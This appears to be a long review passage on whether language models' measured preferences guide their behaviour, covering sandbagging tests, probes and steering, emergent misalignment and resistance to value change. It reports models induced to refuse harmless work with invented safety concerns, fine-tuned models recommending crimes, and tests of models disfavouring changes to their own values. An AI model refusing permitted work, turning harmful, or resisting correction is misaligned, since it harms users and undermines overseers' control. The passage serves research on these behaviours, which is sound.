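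Those correlations reflect tiny differences in accuracy. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. With so many questions per recipient, even a small difference can produce a steady trend. Refusals on this task were also mixed. One model refused more often for less-preferred recipients, another refused more often for more-preferred ones, and the two models from one provider never refused.

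On longer tasks that required searching the web, writing code or breaking into practice computer systems, no model did significantly better for its five favorite recipients than for its five least favorite. Slama and colleagues warn that this test could have missed small effects. Each model attempted the 53 web and coding tasks five times for each recipient, or 1,325 attempts for each group of five. If a model succeeded half the time and the attempts were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four percentage points between the groups. An effect as small as the one on reading questions would not have been detectable.

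Slama and colleagues were interested in *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A model could hardly sandbag in pursuit of its own preferences if those preferences had no influence on its work. In a revised summary from August 2026, the researchers note that they did not measure sandbagging directly.

### Rewards for better writing

A reading question leaves little room for effort, because a model either finds the answer or doesn't. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for tasks on which models could do noticeably better if given a reason to. Before settling on a method, they found that telling models to do their best did not improve results on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The instruction did improve persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations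 from Chinese, so they used those tasks.

They first measured the preferences of seven models by forced choice, in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The preferences were coherent by the usual tests. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, and within any one group, saving more lives almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

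The researchers then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries, one to win an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one to win an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without being told about the rewards.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | Clear effects among 28 pairings of model and task |
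|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward or less preferred reward | 51.2% | 0 |
| Preferred reward or a children's hospital | 48.6% | 1 |
| Instruction to try harder or no instruction | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | – |

The preferred reward made no detectable difference. Excluding ties, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate ran from 48.7% to 53.6%. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, so even at the top of that range, the preferred reward would have produced only about three more wins than losses per 100 comparisons.

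The other rows help interpret this result. Telling the models to try harder improved their entries, and the judges noticed, so the judges could tell good writing from better writing and the models were not already writing as well as they could. The models also did not simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor, because their entries got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, such as research on weapons aimed at ethnic groups. The entries were still worse after the researchers removed outright refusals.

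In three of the four areas, even the less preferred outcome was good, because it saved someone's life. A model might work equally hard for any good cause, in which case comparing two of them would show no difference in effort. Zhou and Ackerman therefore also compared rewards with a competition that had no stated outcome. The models did no better with a higher-ranked reward, even when it was saving 1,000 people.

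The judges tended to favor longer reports, which complicates the comparison between the rows. The instruction to try harder made reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while the preferred reward added fewer than two words. Part of the 76.8% may therefore reflect length, though translations also became more fluent, which length alone would not explain.

### Objections to the writing experiment

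When Ackerman presented the experiment online, one reader objected that the models could probably tell that the stakes were fictional. A person who didn't believe the sponsor was real would have no reason to write a better essay for it. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes described in the same kind of prompt did change the models' behavior. He added that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning, which much more often treated the situation as real.

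The second part of the reply is more persuasive than the first. Developers train models to avoid helping with weapons even in fiction, so a mention of weapons might weaken an essay whether or not the model believed the sponsor was real. A better test would use a disliked outcome that developers have not trained models to avoid. The experiment offers slight evidence of this kind. Rewards seemed to matter when the two utilities were furthest apart, and Ackerman traced this to political policies, where models appeared to write worse for the policies they ranked lowest. Across the whole experiment, however, larger differences in utility did not lead to more wins.

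Another reader suggested that training had pushed the quality of the writing as high as it would go, or had removed the link between quality and preference. Ackerman noted that models wrote better when told to try harder, so quality had not reached its limit. The second explanation is harder to dismiss. Developers reward models for being helpful to everyone, and Slama and colleagues also suggest that this could suppress the effect of preferences on performance. Testing models before post-training might show whether it does. Ackerman agreed that this would be interesting, but saw no reason to expect those models to act on their preferences more than post-trained models do.

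If training did cut the link between preferences and effort, the models may still have values. A conscientious translator may care which charity receives her fee and still work equally hard for any of them, because she values doing her job well. Zhou and Ackerman did not test people, so we don't know how much better a person would write to save 1,000 lives in a competition with an unlikely sponsor. Their conclusion that measured preferences are not desires is therefore too strong. On the dispositional view of desire, though, a preference that never affects effort is a weaker desire than one that does, and the experiment shows that how highly a model ranks an outcome doesn't predict how hard it will work for it.

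### Rooms, coins and reported motivation

Two other experiments found a closer connection between what models report and what they do. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. When they could choose any topic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned consciousness most often. The researchers then put each model in a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room had letters on the model's favorite topics, and the other three had programming problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could go where it liked, and it answered every letter it read.

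In some sessions, visits began to cost coins after the model had read four letters. It had 200 coins, and entering the favorite room cost 20 while entering the room of criticism cost two. In other sessions, the model earned two coins for entering the favorite room and 20 for entering the room of criticism. Animal researchers use similar trade-offs to find out how much an animal wants something.

Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between the topics models said they liked and the rooms they visited, though the correlations were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. The coin results are harder to interpret, because a model that keeps visiting its favorite room at 20 coins a time may care a great deal about the topics or may attach no value to coins. The models also knew what each room contained, so visiting the room about consciousness was close to repeating an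 earlier answer. Tagliabue and Dung assume that the visits reflect preferences rather than a tendency to please people.

Models also answered a questionnaire about well-being, with questions on autonomy and purpose in life. Their scores generally changed when they were given irrelevant instructions, such as putting a flower emoji after every word. Their movements between rooms therefore seem a better guide to their preferences than what they say about their well-being.

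Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion and higher ones to explaining computer code. In separate conversations, the researchers offered a model pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and carry it out. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. The researchers stopped the model as soon as it had chosen, so the test measures which task a model picks, not whether it would finish the task.

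Motivation ratings also correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work when models did the tasks separately, as judged by another language model. This could be because motivation improves work, or because models give low ratings to tasks they can't do well. Ackerman made a similar point when a reader raised this study as a challenge to his own. In his study, he held the task constant and changed only the reward, so a model's expectation of success couldn't affect the comparison.

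The part of the study that held the task constant fits his results better. Nahum and colleagues added a sentence before each task, such as a promise of $1,000 for completing it. This raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on effort and performance. Threatening to take money away worked somewhat better and made the answers longer. Discouragement had the most reliable effects. When a message told the model that the task was probably too hard and that "there is no point in trying hard", its work got worse. That message is close to an instruction not to try, so it resembles Zhou and Ackerman's effort instruction more than their rewards.

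### Games and longer tasks

Preferences measured one at a time may also fail when several of them conflict. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open-weight models 15 tests of concern for other people, equality and the environment, ten of them established and five of their own design. The same models then played three games with a partner that followed a fixed rule. In both settings the researchers fitted one utility function, which, apart from a constant, is

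U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights on money, equality and the environment are m, q and e, and a is the share of concern about money that goes to the partner.

In one game, a player can give up tokens to produce a return for both players. Suppose each token given up returns 0.5 tokens to the giver, for a net loss of 0.5, and 0.8 to the partner. If only money matters and the model puts weight a on its partner's payoff and 1 − a on its own, then at a = 0.5 giving up a token raises utility by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15, so the model should give. At a = 0, giving lowers utility by 0.5, so the model should keep everything.

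In the 15 tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their partner's earnings and their own. In every game, they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight. They also put less weight on the environment than in the tests, and they earned more for themselves than the tests had predicted. Abels and colleagues allowed for limited planning, random errors and a habit of repeating moves, so these are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The models may have treated the rules and tokens as a sign that they were supposed to win, in which case their selfishness would be part of playing a game.

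Preferences fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others. The models therefore seem to have a pattern of behavior across games that the 15 tests don't detect. Some of the predictive success may come from habits, such as how often a model makes random moves, which Abels and colleagues carried over along with the preferences.

A Federal Reserve study, *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), found a similar loss of structure in longer tasks. When models divided money between themselves and someone else, most preferred equal shares, and more strongly than people usually do. In a second experiment, the models played job seekers who accepted or rejected a series of offers. The lowest offer someone will accept shows how patient they are, but if they accept $20 an hour and later reject $22 in the same circumstances, no level of patience explains both decisions. The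 models' answers were harder to fit to any consistent preference than their choices about dividing money. The preference for equal shares was also easy to weaken, since hiding the social side of the decision moved models toward taking more for themselves.

### Where the predictions hold

Measured preferences predict behavior best when the behavior also involves comparing the same options. A model recommends the charities it prefers and picks the tasks it rates highly. Its preferences also affect how readily it gives advice. They predict choices in moral dilemmas less well, and mainly when the model already had a firm view. They predict almost nothing about how well a model will write or reason when an outcome it prefers depends on the result, and they can give misleading predictions in games where the model's own earnings are at stake.

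Biases measured in one format don't always predict decisions either. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs in a word task but does not systematically favor men when choosing people for those jobs. So a preference can't be called a bias just because it fails to predict decisions. Whether researchers explain a pattern as a value or a bias, they need to specify the situations in which they expect it to appear.

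Much of what agents do affects outcomes that nobody has asked them to compare, and the existing experiments don't test this kind of work. In the advice experiments, someone asks the model to compare two outcomes, and in the writing experiment, the outcome is unrelated to the work. An agent that plans deliveries of medicine for a relief organization affects which countries get help first, though nobody asks it to rank them. Researchers could swap the countries' names while keeping the needs, costs and distances the same. If the deliveries followed the model's ranking of nationalities, the ranking would be guiding action without anyone requesting it. If they followed only need and cost, the ranking would look more like a set of answers the model gives when asked to compare.

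## Evidence from inside the model and from further training

If an agent's ranking of countries guided its deliveries of medicine, an internal representation of that ranking would have to influence the model's decisions. Researchers have looked for such representations in models' activations. They have also retrained models on one narrow topic to see what else changes, because if a model's value judgments are coherent, changing one should change related ones.

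### How probes and steering work

A model's activations form a long list of numbers, which it revises in successive layers. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the list has 5,376 numbers and there are 62 layers. A preference probe can be a simple weighted sum of those numbers:

predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the activations. A computer sets the weights w and the constant b so that the predictions match utilities fitted to the model's choices.

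*Steering* uses the same weights to change the activations. Suppose the list has only two activations, 3 and 1, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0. The predicted utility is 5. Adding half of each weight to the matching activation changes the list to 4 and 0.5 and raises the prediction to 7.5. The arithmetic guarantees this rise, so the meaningful test is whether the model then chooses differently.

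A probe can accurately predict a model's choices without detecting how the model evaluates its options. If a model likes math problems, for example, a probe can predict many of its choices just by detecting math. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report posted online for comment, describes two tests for this. Researchers can try the probe on a topic that was missing from its training data, or change the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. A probe that only detects topics should do badly on both tests.

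Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities did, and probes on deeper layers did better. So the activations contain information about the ranking. But the experiment included neither of the two checks, and a probe could have succeeded by detecting how favorably people usually write about cures and asteroids.

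### A preference direction

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition math and harmful requests. They gave each model two tasks at a time, and it chose one and completed it. They used these choices to fit a utility to each task, then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on 1,000 others.

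| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of probe with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same for topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Largest change in choices from steering, in a direct comparison of the models | 94 points | 6 points |

The probe's accuracy fell only a little on new topics. The researchers also trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns the content of a text into numbers. It did worse, especially on new topics. The earlier online report includes a similar comparison on Gemma. On new topics, the correlation was 0.82 for Gemma's own activations and 0.35 for a text encoder, though that encoder was much smaller.

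In the same report, a probe trained on activations from Gemma before post-training reached 0.63, although that network had not yet learned to be the Assistant. The report leaves open whether the network already represented what different characters like, or represented facts about the tasks that correlate with the Assistant's preferences.

For the other check, Gilg and colleagues changed the models' preferences with prompts such as "you adore cheese". On tasks about the subject of the prompt, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 on tasks where the two preferences conflicted, such as a math problem about cheese for a model that usually likes math but was prompted to dislike cheese. In another version, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. The probe then ranked the task matching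 that sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

A probe that detected only the task's topic could not have done this, but one that detected both a liking for cheese in the prompt and cheese in the task might have, without detecting any evaluation by the model itself.

### The evil persona

An experiment with an evil persona addresses that worry. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a reply that complied with each request, and read Gemma's activations at the end of the reply. With the default Assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. When the researchers told Gemma in a prompt that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys suffering, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. The text encoder's probe, applied to the same conversations, scored harmful tasks lower in both cases, by 3.23 for the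 Assistant and 1.01 for Kross.

The reversal is the best evidence that the probe measures something evaluative, but it appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at either point, the gap shrank without reversing. The text encoder's scores also changed with some personas, since its scores for true and false statements reversed when the model was prompted to lie.

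The probe may also measure more than preference. It separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a smaller Qwen model that tracks the model's confidence that it will do well on its current task. If models tend to choose tasks on which they have high confidence, a preference probe could partly be measuring confidence. Repeating the experiment with tasks of equal difficulty would help separate preference from confidence.

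### Steering the choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. At a strength equal to 6% of the activations' usual size, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, Gemma chose that same task about 1% of the time. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

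The direction also changed Gemma's behavior when it wasn't choosing between tasks. Pushing Gemma one way along the direction made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify the refusals. Pushing it the other way made it comply with 65% of harmful requests that it had previously always refused, and turn away some ordinary work as beneath it. Its stated willingness ranged from 0 to 12, beyond both ends of the 1-to-10 scale. The direction therefore seems to control Gemma's general readiness to engage as well as its preference between two tasks.

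The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs on which Gemma was undecided. It used a steering direction from layer 31, but steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26 in the later experiments, so the choice of layer may explain much of the difference.

Qwen's results are harder to explain. Its probe predicted preferences better than Gemma's, yet steering barely changed its choices, even at much greater strengths. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a direction that detects a concept well can have little effect when used to steer it, so Qwen may have an internal preference that this method can detect but not change.

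When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, the model's usual choice stayed the same in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. Millière and Buckner's test of representation requires the model to use the information a probe finds. Steering shows that Gemma can respond to this direction, but the removal experiment suggests that it usually has other ways to reach the same choice. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one or that Gemma needs it.

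### Whose preferences the probe reads

Gilg and colleagues tested whether different personas represent preferences in the same way. They gave Gemma six personas besides the Assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character named Damien Kross. They then measured each persona's preferences and tried to predict them with the probe they had trained on the Assistant.

The evil persona is the most useful case because its preferences correlate slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). If the probe always tracked the Assistant's preferences, its predictions would have about the same correlation with the evil persona's preferences, but the actual correlation was +0.24. The probe also predicted the preferences of each of the other five personas better than the Assistant's preferences did. Steering with the Assistant's direction changed the choices of all six personas and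 could make the evil persona pick a helpful task.

These results suggest that the network provides a scale of preference that is partly shared across characters, and that each character determines where tasks fall on it. On this reading, the values belong to the character, which fits Marks and colleagues' comparison of the network to an operating system.

If the network were instead a single agent playing different personas, probes trained on those personas might be expected to lean toward that agent's preferences. But Gilg and colleagues found that each probe leaned toward the preferences of the persona it was trained on, and that the predictions leaned no more strongly toward the Assistant's preferences than toward the mathematician's. A hidden agent could still have preferences that never affect which task it picks, and this experiment would not detect them.

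The sharing is also weaker than the steering results suggest. A correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the evil persona's preferences unexplained, and the correlation was −0.16 in the earlier report for a version of the same character. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the probes hardly transferred, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. But in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the original model did transfer to fine-tuned characters. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress many characters' preferences into a common form, while larger models keep them separate. A safety team using a probe trained on the Assistant could then miss what a retrained model prefers.

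### Priorities between values

A value system also has to settle conflicts between values. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. In one, a user wants a five-star review of a café they have never visited, so honesty conflicts with helpfulness. In most of the experiments, Che and Wu told the model which value to put first. Another language model then scored how well the reply preserved each value.

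Che and Wu asked whether one internal quantity could predict the results of many such conflicts. In the simplest version, each value i has a position λᵢ on a line, and the predicted margin between two values is

margin(i, j) = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z

where z is a number read from the activations for a particular request and reply. Suppose harmlessness is at 0.5, honesty at 0.3 and helpfulness at −0.4. A high z then favors harmlessness strongly over helpfulness (a gap of 0.9) but only slightly over honesty (0.2). Because other conflicts determine the positions, the formula can predict a conflict between two values without any scored examples of that conflict.

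These predictions were moderately good, averaging between 0.69 and 0.81 for each of five models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering along directions built from other conflicts moved the balance between two values by an average of 43 points in the judge's scores. Directions fitted to the conflict itself moved it by 59 points, and random directions moved it by 3.

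The formula worked best when helpfulness or the user's autonomy was one of the two values. It did worse when two protective values conflicted, and sometimes ranked them in the wrong order, as with honesty and privacy. Much of this pattern could come from a single contrast between giving users what they ask for and holding back, which would be much less than a system of priorities among ten values. A tendency to refuse can't be the whole explanation, since most of the predictive signal remained after Che and Wu removed a refusal direction.

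Protective values were also harder to study, because the models seldom gave up one for another. In the Qwen2.5 models, only 46% of the judge's verdicts on the six main pairs of protective values were decisive, compared with 81% for the original ten pairs. The formula also cannot represent a circular priority for any one request, because the gap from A to C always equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. A moderately good fit therefore doesn't show that the model's priorities are free of cycles.

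### Why internal findings need behavior

Friedman and Duede, who want this kind of research grounded in behavior, point out that a probe for truth might instead detect what is reasonable or what experts widely believe, since most statements would get the same label under all three. Researchers have to observe the model's behavior in varied settings to tell which one the probe detects.

They compare this with research on electric fish, which sense objects through the electric fields they produce. Scientists first studied how the fish respond to signals covering the whole body. They later watched the fish hunt and realized that prey produce narrow signals. Testing those signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier tests had missed. Likewise, a choice between two tasks may reveal only the part of a model that handles such choices.

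One reply is that preference probes are already grounded in behavior, because researchers train them on choices and test them by using them to change choices. Studying the model's internals also showed whether an evil persona represents the harmful tasks it chooses in the same way as the Assistant represents the tasks it likes, which the persona's choices alone could not show. Friedman and Duede accept that internal research is worth pursuing, and deny only that it provides all, or even most, of the explanation.

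Their objection still applies to the narrow range of settings. A better test would be to read the probe while an agent works on a long job without being asked to choose. If low scores predicted which parts of the job the agent would later put off or do carelessly, the direction would have a role beyond the choice experiments.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can test whether a model's values are connected by retraining it, without having to find the connections inside it. If a model had only separate biases, changing one should leave the others alone. The best-known counterexample is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then behaved harmfully on unrelated prompts, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

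Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that in the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared.

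The comparison with the security course shows that the main cause was what the code implied about whoever supplied it, rather than the code itself. The model's conduct in different areas must therefore have been connected in some way. But even on the selected questions, 80% of the answers were not misaligned, so the training didn't simply replace one stable set of values with another.

### A connected value system or a change of persona

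One explanation is that the model's evaluations depend on each other. Learning to harm users through bad code would weaken a general concern for people, which would change its other judgments. The other explanation is that the training changes which character the network plays. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so the network starts to write as that kind of person.

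Several follow-up studies support the view that harmful fine-tuning changes the model's persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that changed during harmful fine-tuning in four open-weight models. Features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger, while those related to the Assistant's identity grew weaker. Steering a single feature could cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model to nearly its original behavior.

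In one study, fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and replies made from the same content did. A persona account explains this well, because a model trained on its own replies learns how the Assistant behaves, while one trained on a document may learn only how someone else writes.

Nadaf tested whether the persona existed in the model before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5 14B process the same replies after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed the shared part throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to the original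 model, misalignment rose with the amount he added, reaching 45.4%.

The removal result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data. A model that learned nothing from that data wouldn't show the broad effect either, whichever explanation is right. Nadaf's fine-tuning on code also did not reproduce the original contrast, since misaligned answers were at least as common after training on the educational version. Adding the persona to an untouched model is better evidence, because it produced misalignment without any harmful training.

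The change can also depend on context. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research in which, after later training on harmless data, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but it still appeared on prompts resembling the harmful training data. A model that can play two characters could behave this way. If the harmful training had weakened its concern for people in general, we would expect the misalignment to appear more widely.

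Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training instead damages the network's ability to keep personas distinct. They had models answer questionnaires as various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the models' answers became more extreme, and their answers to the same question as the same character became less consistent. If they are right, some of the broad change is a loss of consistency, which does not support the idea of a connected value system.

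Connections between values are easier to see when training is less extreme. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes training models on one value at a time and measuring the effect on others. The trained value usually changed most, but the side effects followed similar patterns in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that training a model to be helpful reduced its compassion for animals, while training in coding had no significant effect. Changing one value seems to affect some of the others more than the rest.

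The two explanations overlap, because a character consists partly of values that tend to occur together in people. They differ in what connects those values. Suppose researchers trained a model only to refuse requests for recipes containing meat. If reasons connect its values, it should also become more critical of leather and animal testing. If it has adopted the persona of a familiar type of person, it might also change its views on taxes or alternative medicine, which have nothing to do with the treatment of animals. The existing evidence favors a change of persona as the explanation for emergent misalignment, but it doesn't rule out that reasons connect a model's values in other cases.

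### Retraining a model's preferences

Developers might also want to change many preferences at once. Mazeika and colleagues call this *utility control* and tried it on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a larger Llama model to simulate a citizen assembly whose members had ages, jobs, incomes and other details taken from US census records. Six simulated citizens voted on each pair of outcomes. They then trained the smaller model to match the votes. If four of the six citizens chose the first outcome, the model was trained to choose it about two-thirds of the time.

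On questions left out of training, agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These questions used new pairs of the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome had appeared in an average of about 55 training questions. A model could therefore do well by learning a separate score for each outcome, without learning any principle that would apply to new outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also report less political bias after training, which is better evidence of a broad change if the policies they tested were not among the 373 outcomes.

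The effect on written answers was less encouraging. The model named the outcome with the highest utility in 36.6% of its answers to open-ended questions before training and 30.0% afterward. Mazeika and colleagues describe this tendency as mostly preserved, but if the new ranking had fully replaced the old one, it should have guided the answers just as often. The votes came from a language model playing citizens, so the experiment shows that training can move preferences toward a chosen target, but not that real citizens want that target.

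### Resistance to value change

An agent that cares about an outcome has a reason to keep caring about it, since otherwise it would stop pursuing that outcome. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this pattern by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. They measured the size of each reversal as the gap between the two outcomes' current utilities, then had the model compare these futures with ordinary outcomes.

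Larger models rated big reversals of their values lower, relative to small reversals, than smaller models did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models become less willing to have their values changed as they grow, but add that the result does not show current models actively resisting such changes.

The low ratings might have little to do with the model's own values. A big reversal often means coming to prefer something terrible, such as an asteroid strike over a free kayak, and almost anyone would dislike a future in which any AI system had that preference. Larger models may also understand the description better. Researchers could check by describing the same reversal in a different AI system or in a person. If the model rated those futures just as low, the ratings would reflect the new preference itself. If it rated its own reversal much lower, that would be a sign that it places special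 weight on keeping its present values.

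## Values observed in real use

Users ask a model for help with things like a cover letter or a family quarrel, and the model's reply puts some considerations ahead of others. Developers have records of millions of these conversations, which show how a model behaves outside experiments.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, began *Values in the Wild* with 700,000 conversations between users and Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a subjective judgment. They counted any consideration about what is good or desirable as a value if it appeared to influence a reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named the values in it, using one to four words for each. It listed a user's values only if the user had stated them, but it could infer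 Claude's values from the replies.

Those inferences could be based on very little evidence. The researchers tried the method on a public conversation in which a chatbot had shortened the name of an artificial pudding for a shopping site, and got the labels helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Almost any competent reply would have received the same labels, and they don't show what the model would give up for clarity.

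The method found 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%. The common values also varied least across tasks. Many rarer ones depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually frequent in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events.

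Claude's values also varied with the user's. In conversations where the user expressed or implied a value, Claude supported it about two-thirds of the time and resisted it about 8% of the time. Resistance was most typical when users expressed values such as "rule-breaking", and Claude then tended to express values such as "ethical boundaries". Claude was unusually likely both to strongly support and to strongly resist "creative freedom", presumably because some users invoked it for a novel and others for content that Claude refuses to write.

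Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of conversations where it supported the user and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues ask whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. Some of the mirroring follows from the labeler's instructions to look for places where the AI helps users achieve their values. If a user asks for clarity and gets a clear paragraph, both the user and Claude receive the label "clarity".

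Differences between models are hard to interpret because people use the models for different things. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Opus's rate was slightly lower than that of the main sample, which was 91% Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in both creative writing (7.9% vs. 9.4%) and software development (0% vs. 0.7%). Opus users asked for much more fiction and academic writing, which may explain its higher overall rate.

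### From 3,307 values to four axes

Anthropic's next study, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's values. It covered 309,815 conversations, divided about equally among three models and 20 languages. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 by hand, and a Claude model marked whether each one was present in each conversation. They then looked for values that tended to appear together and summarized these patterns as four axes.

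| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Warmth–rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
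| Candor–execution | Honesty, transparency | Results, optimization | Dutch | Indonesian |

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. If the 339 labels varied independently and by equal amounts, any four axes would account for only about 1%, so the labels have some structure. But part of that structure may come from the vocabulary, because "warmth", "positivity" and "encouragement" are close in meaning, and a labeler that applies one will often apply the others.

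The models differed only slightly. On the deference–caution axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations toward deference, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 toward deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 toward caution. The largest gap, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, was 0.38. If conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Which of the three models a user was talking to explains only about 3% of the variation on this axis. A user might notice the difference over many conversations but could not count on it in any one.

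Responses in different languages differed most in warmth and candor. Anthropic suggests that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of how good it is. Its researchers don't know whether the differences come from gaps in the training data or from reasonable adaptation to how people talk in each language.

### Questions that force a trade-off

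Ordinary conversations contain few of the value conflicts that would reveal how a model ranks its values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a search of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which found only 23 requests for advice in which two opposed values were both central. This count is conservative because the search ignored conflicts that emerged later in a conversation or during other kinds of task. Still, a week of records can contain thousands of mentions of honesty but very few cases in which honesty conflicted with another value.

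In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) produced such conflicts artificially. They drew random pairs from Anthropic's list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. They also made versions in which the user clearly favored one side. They put over 300,000 of these requests to 12 models, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. In one request, the user asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

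To measure disagreement, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value in each request, from 0 for a reply that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favors it, and every reply received a score. The disagreement on a request is then

D = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

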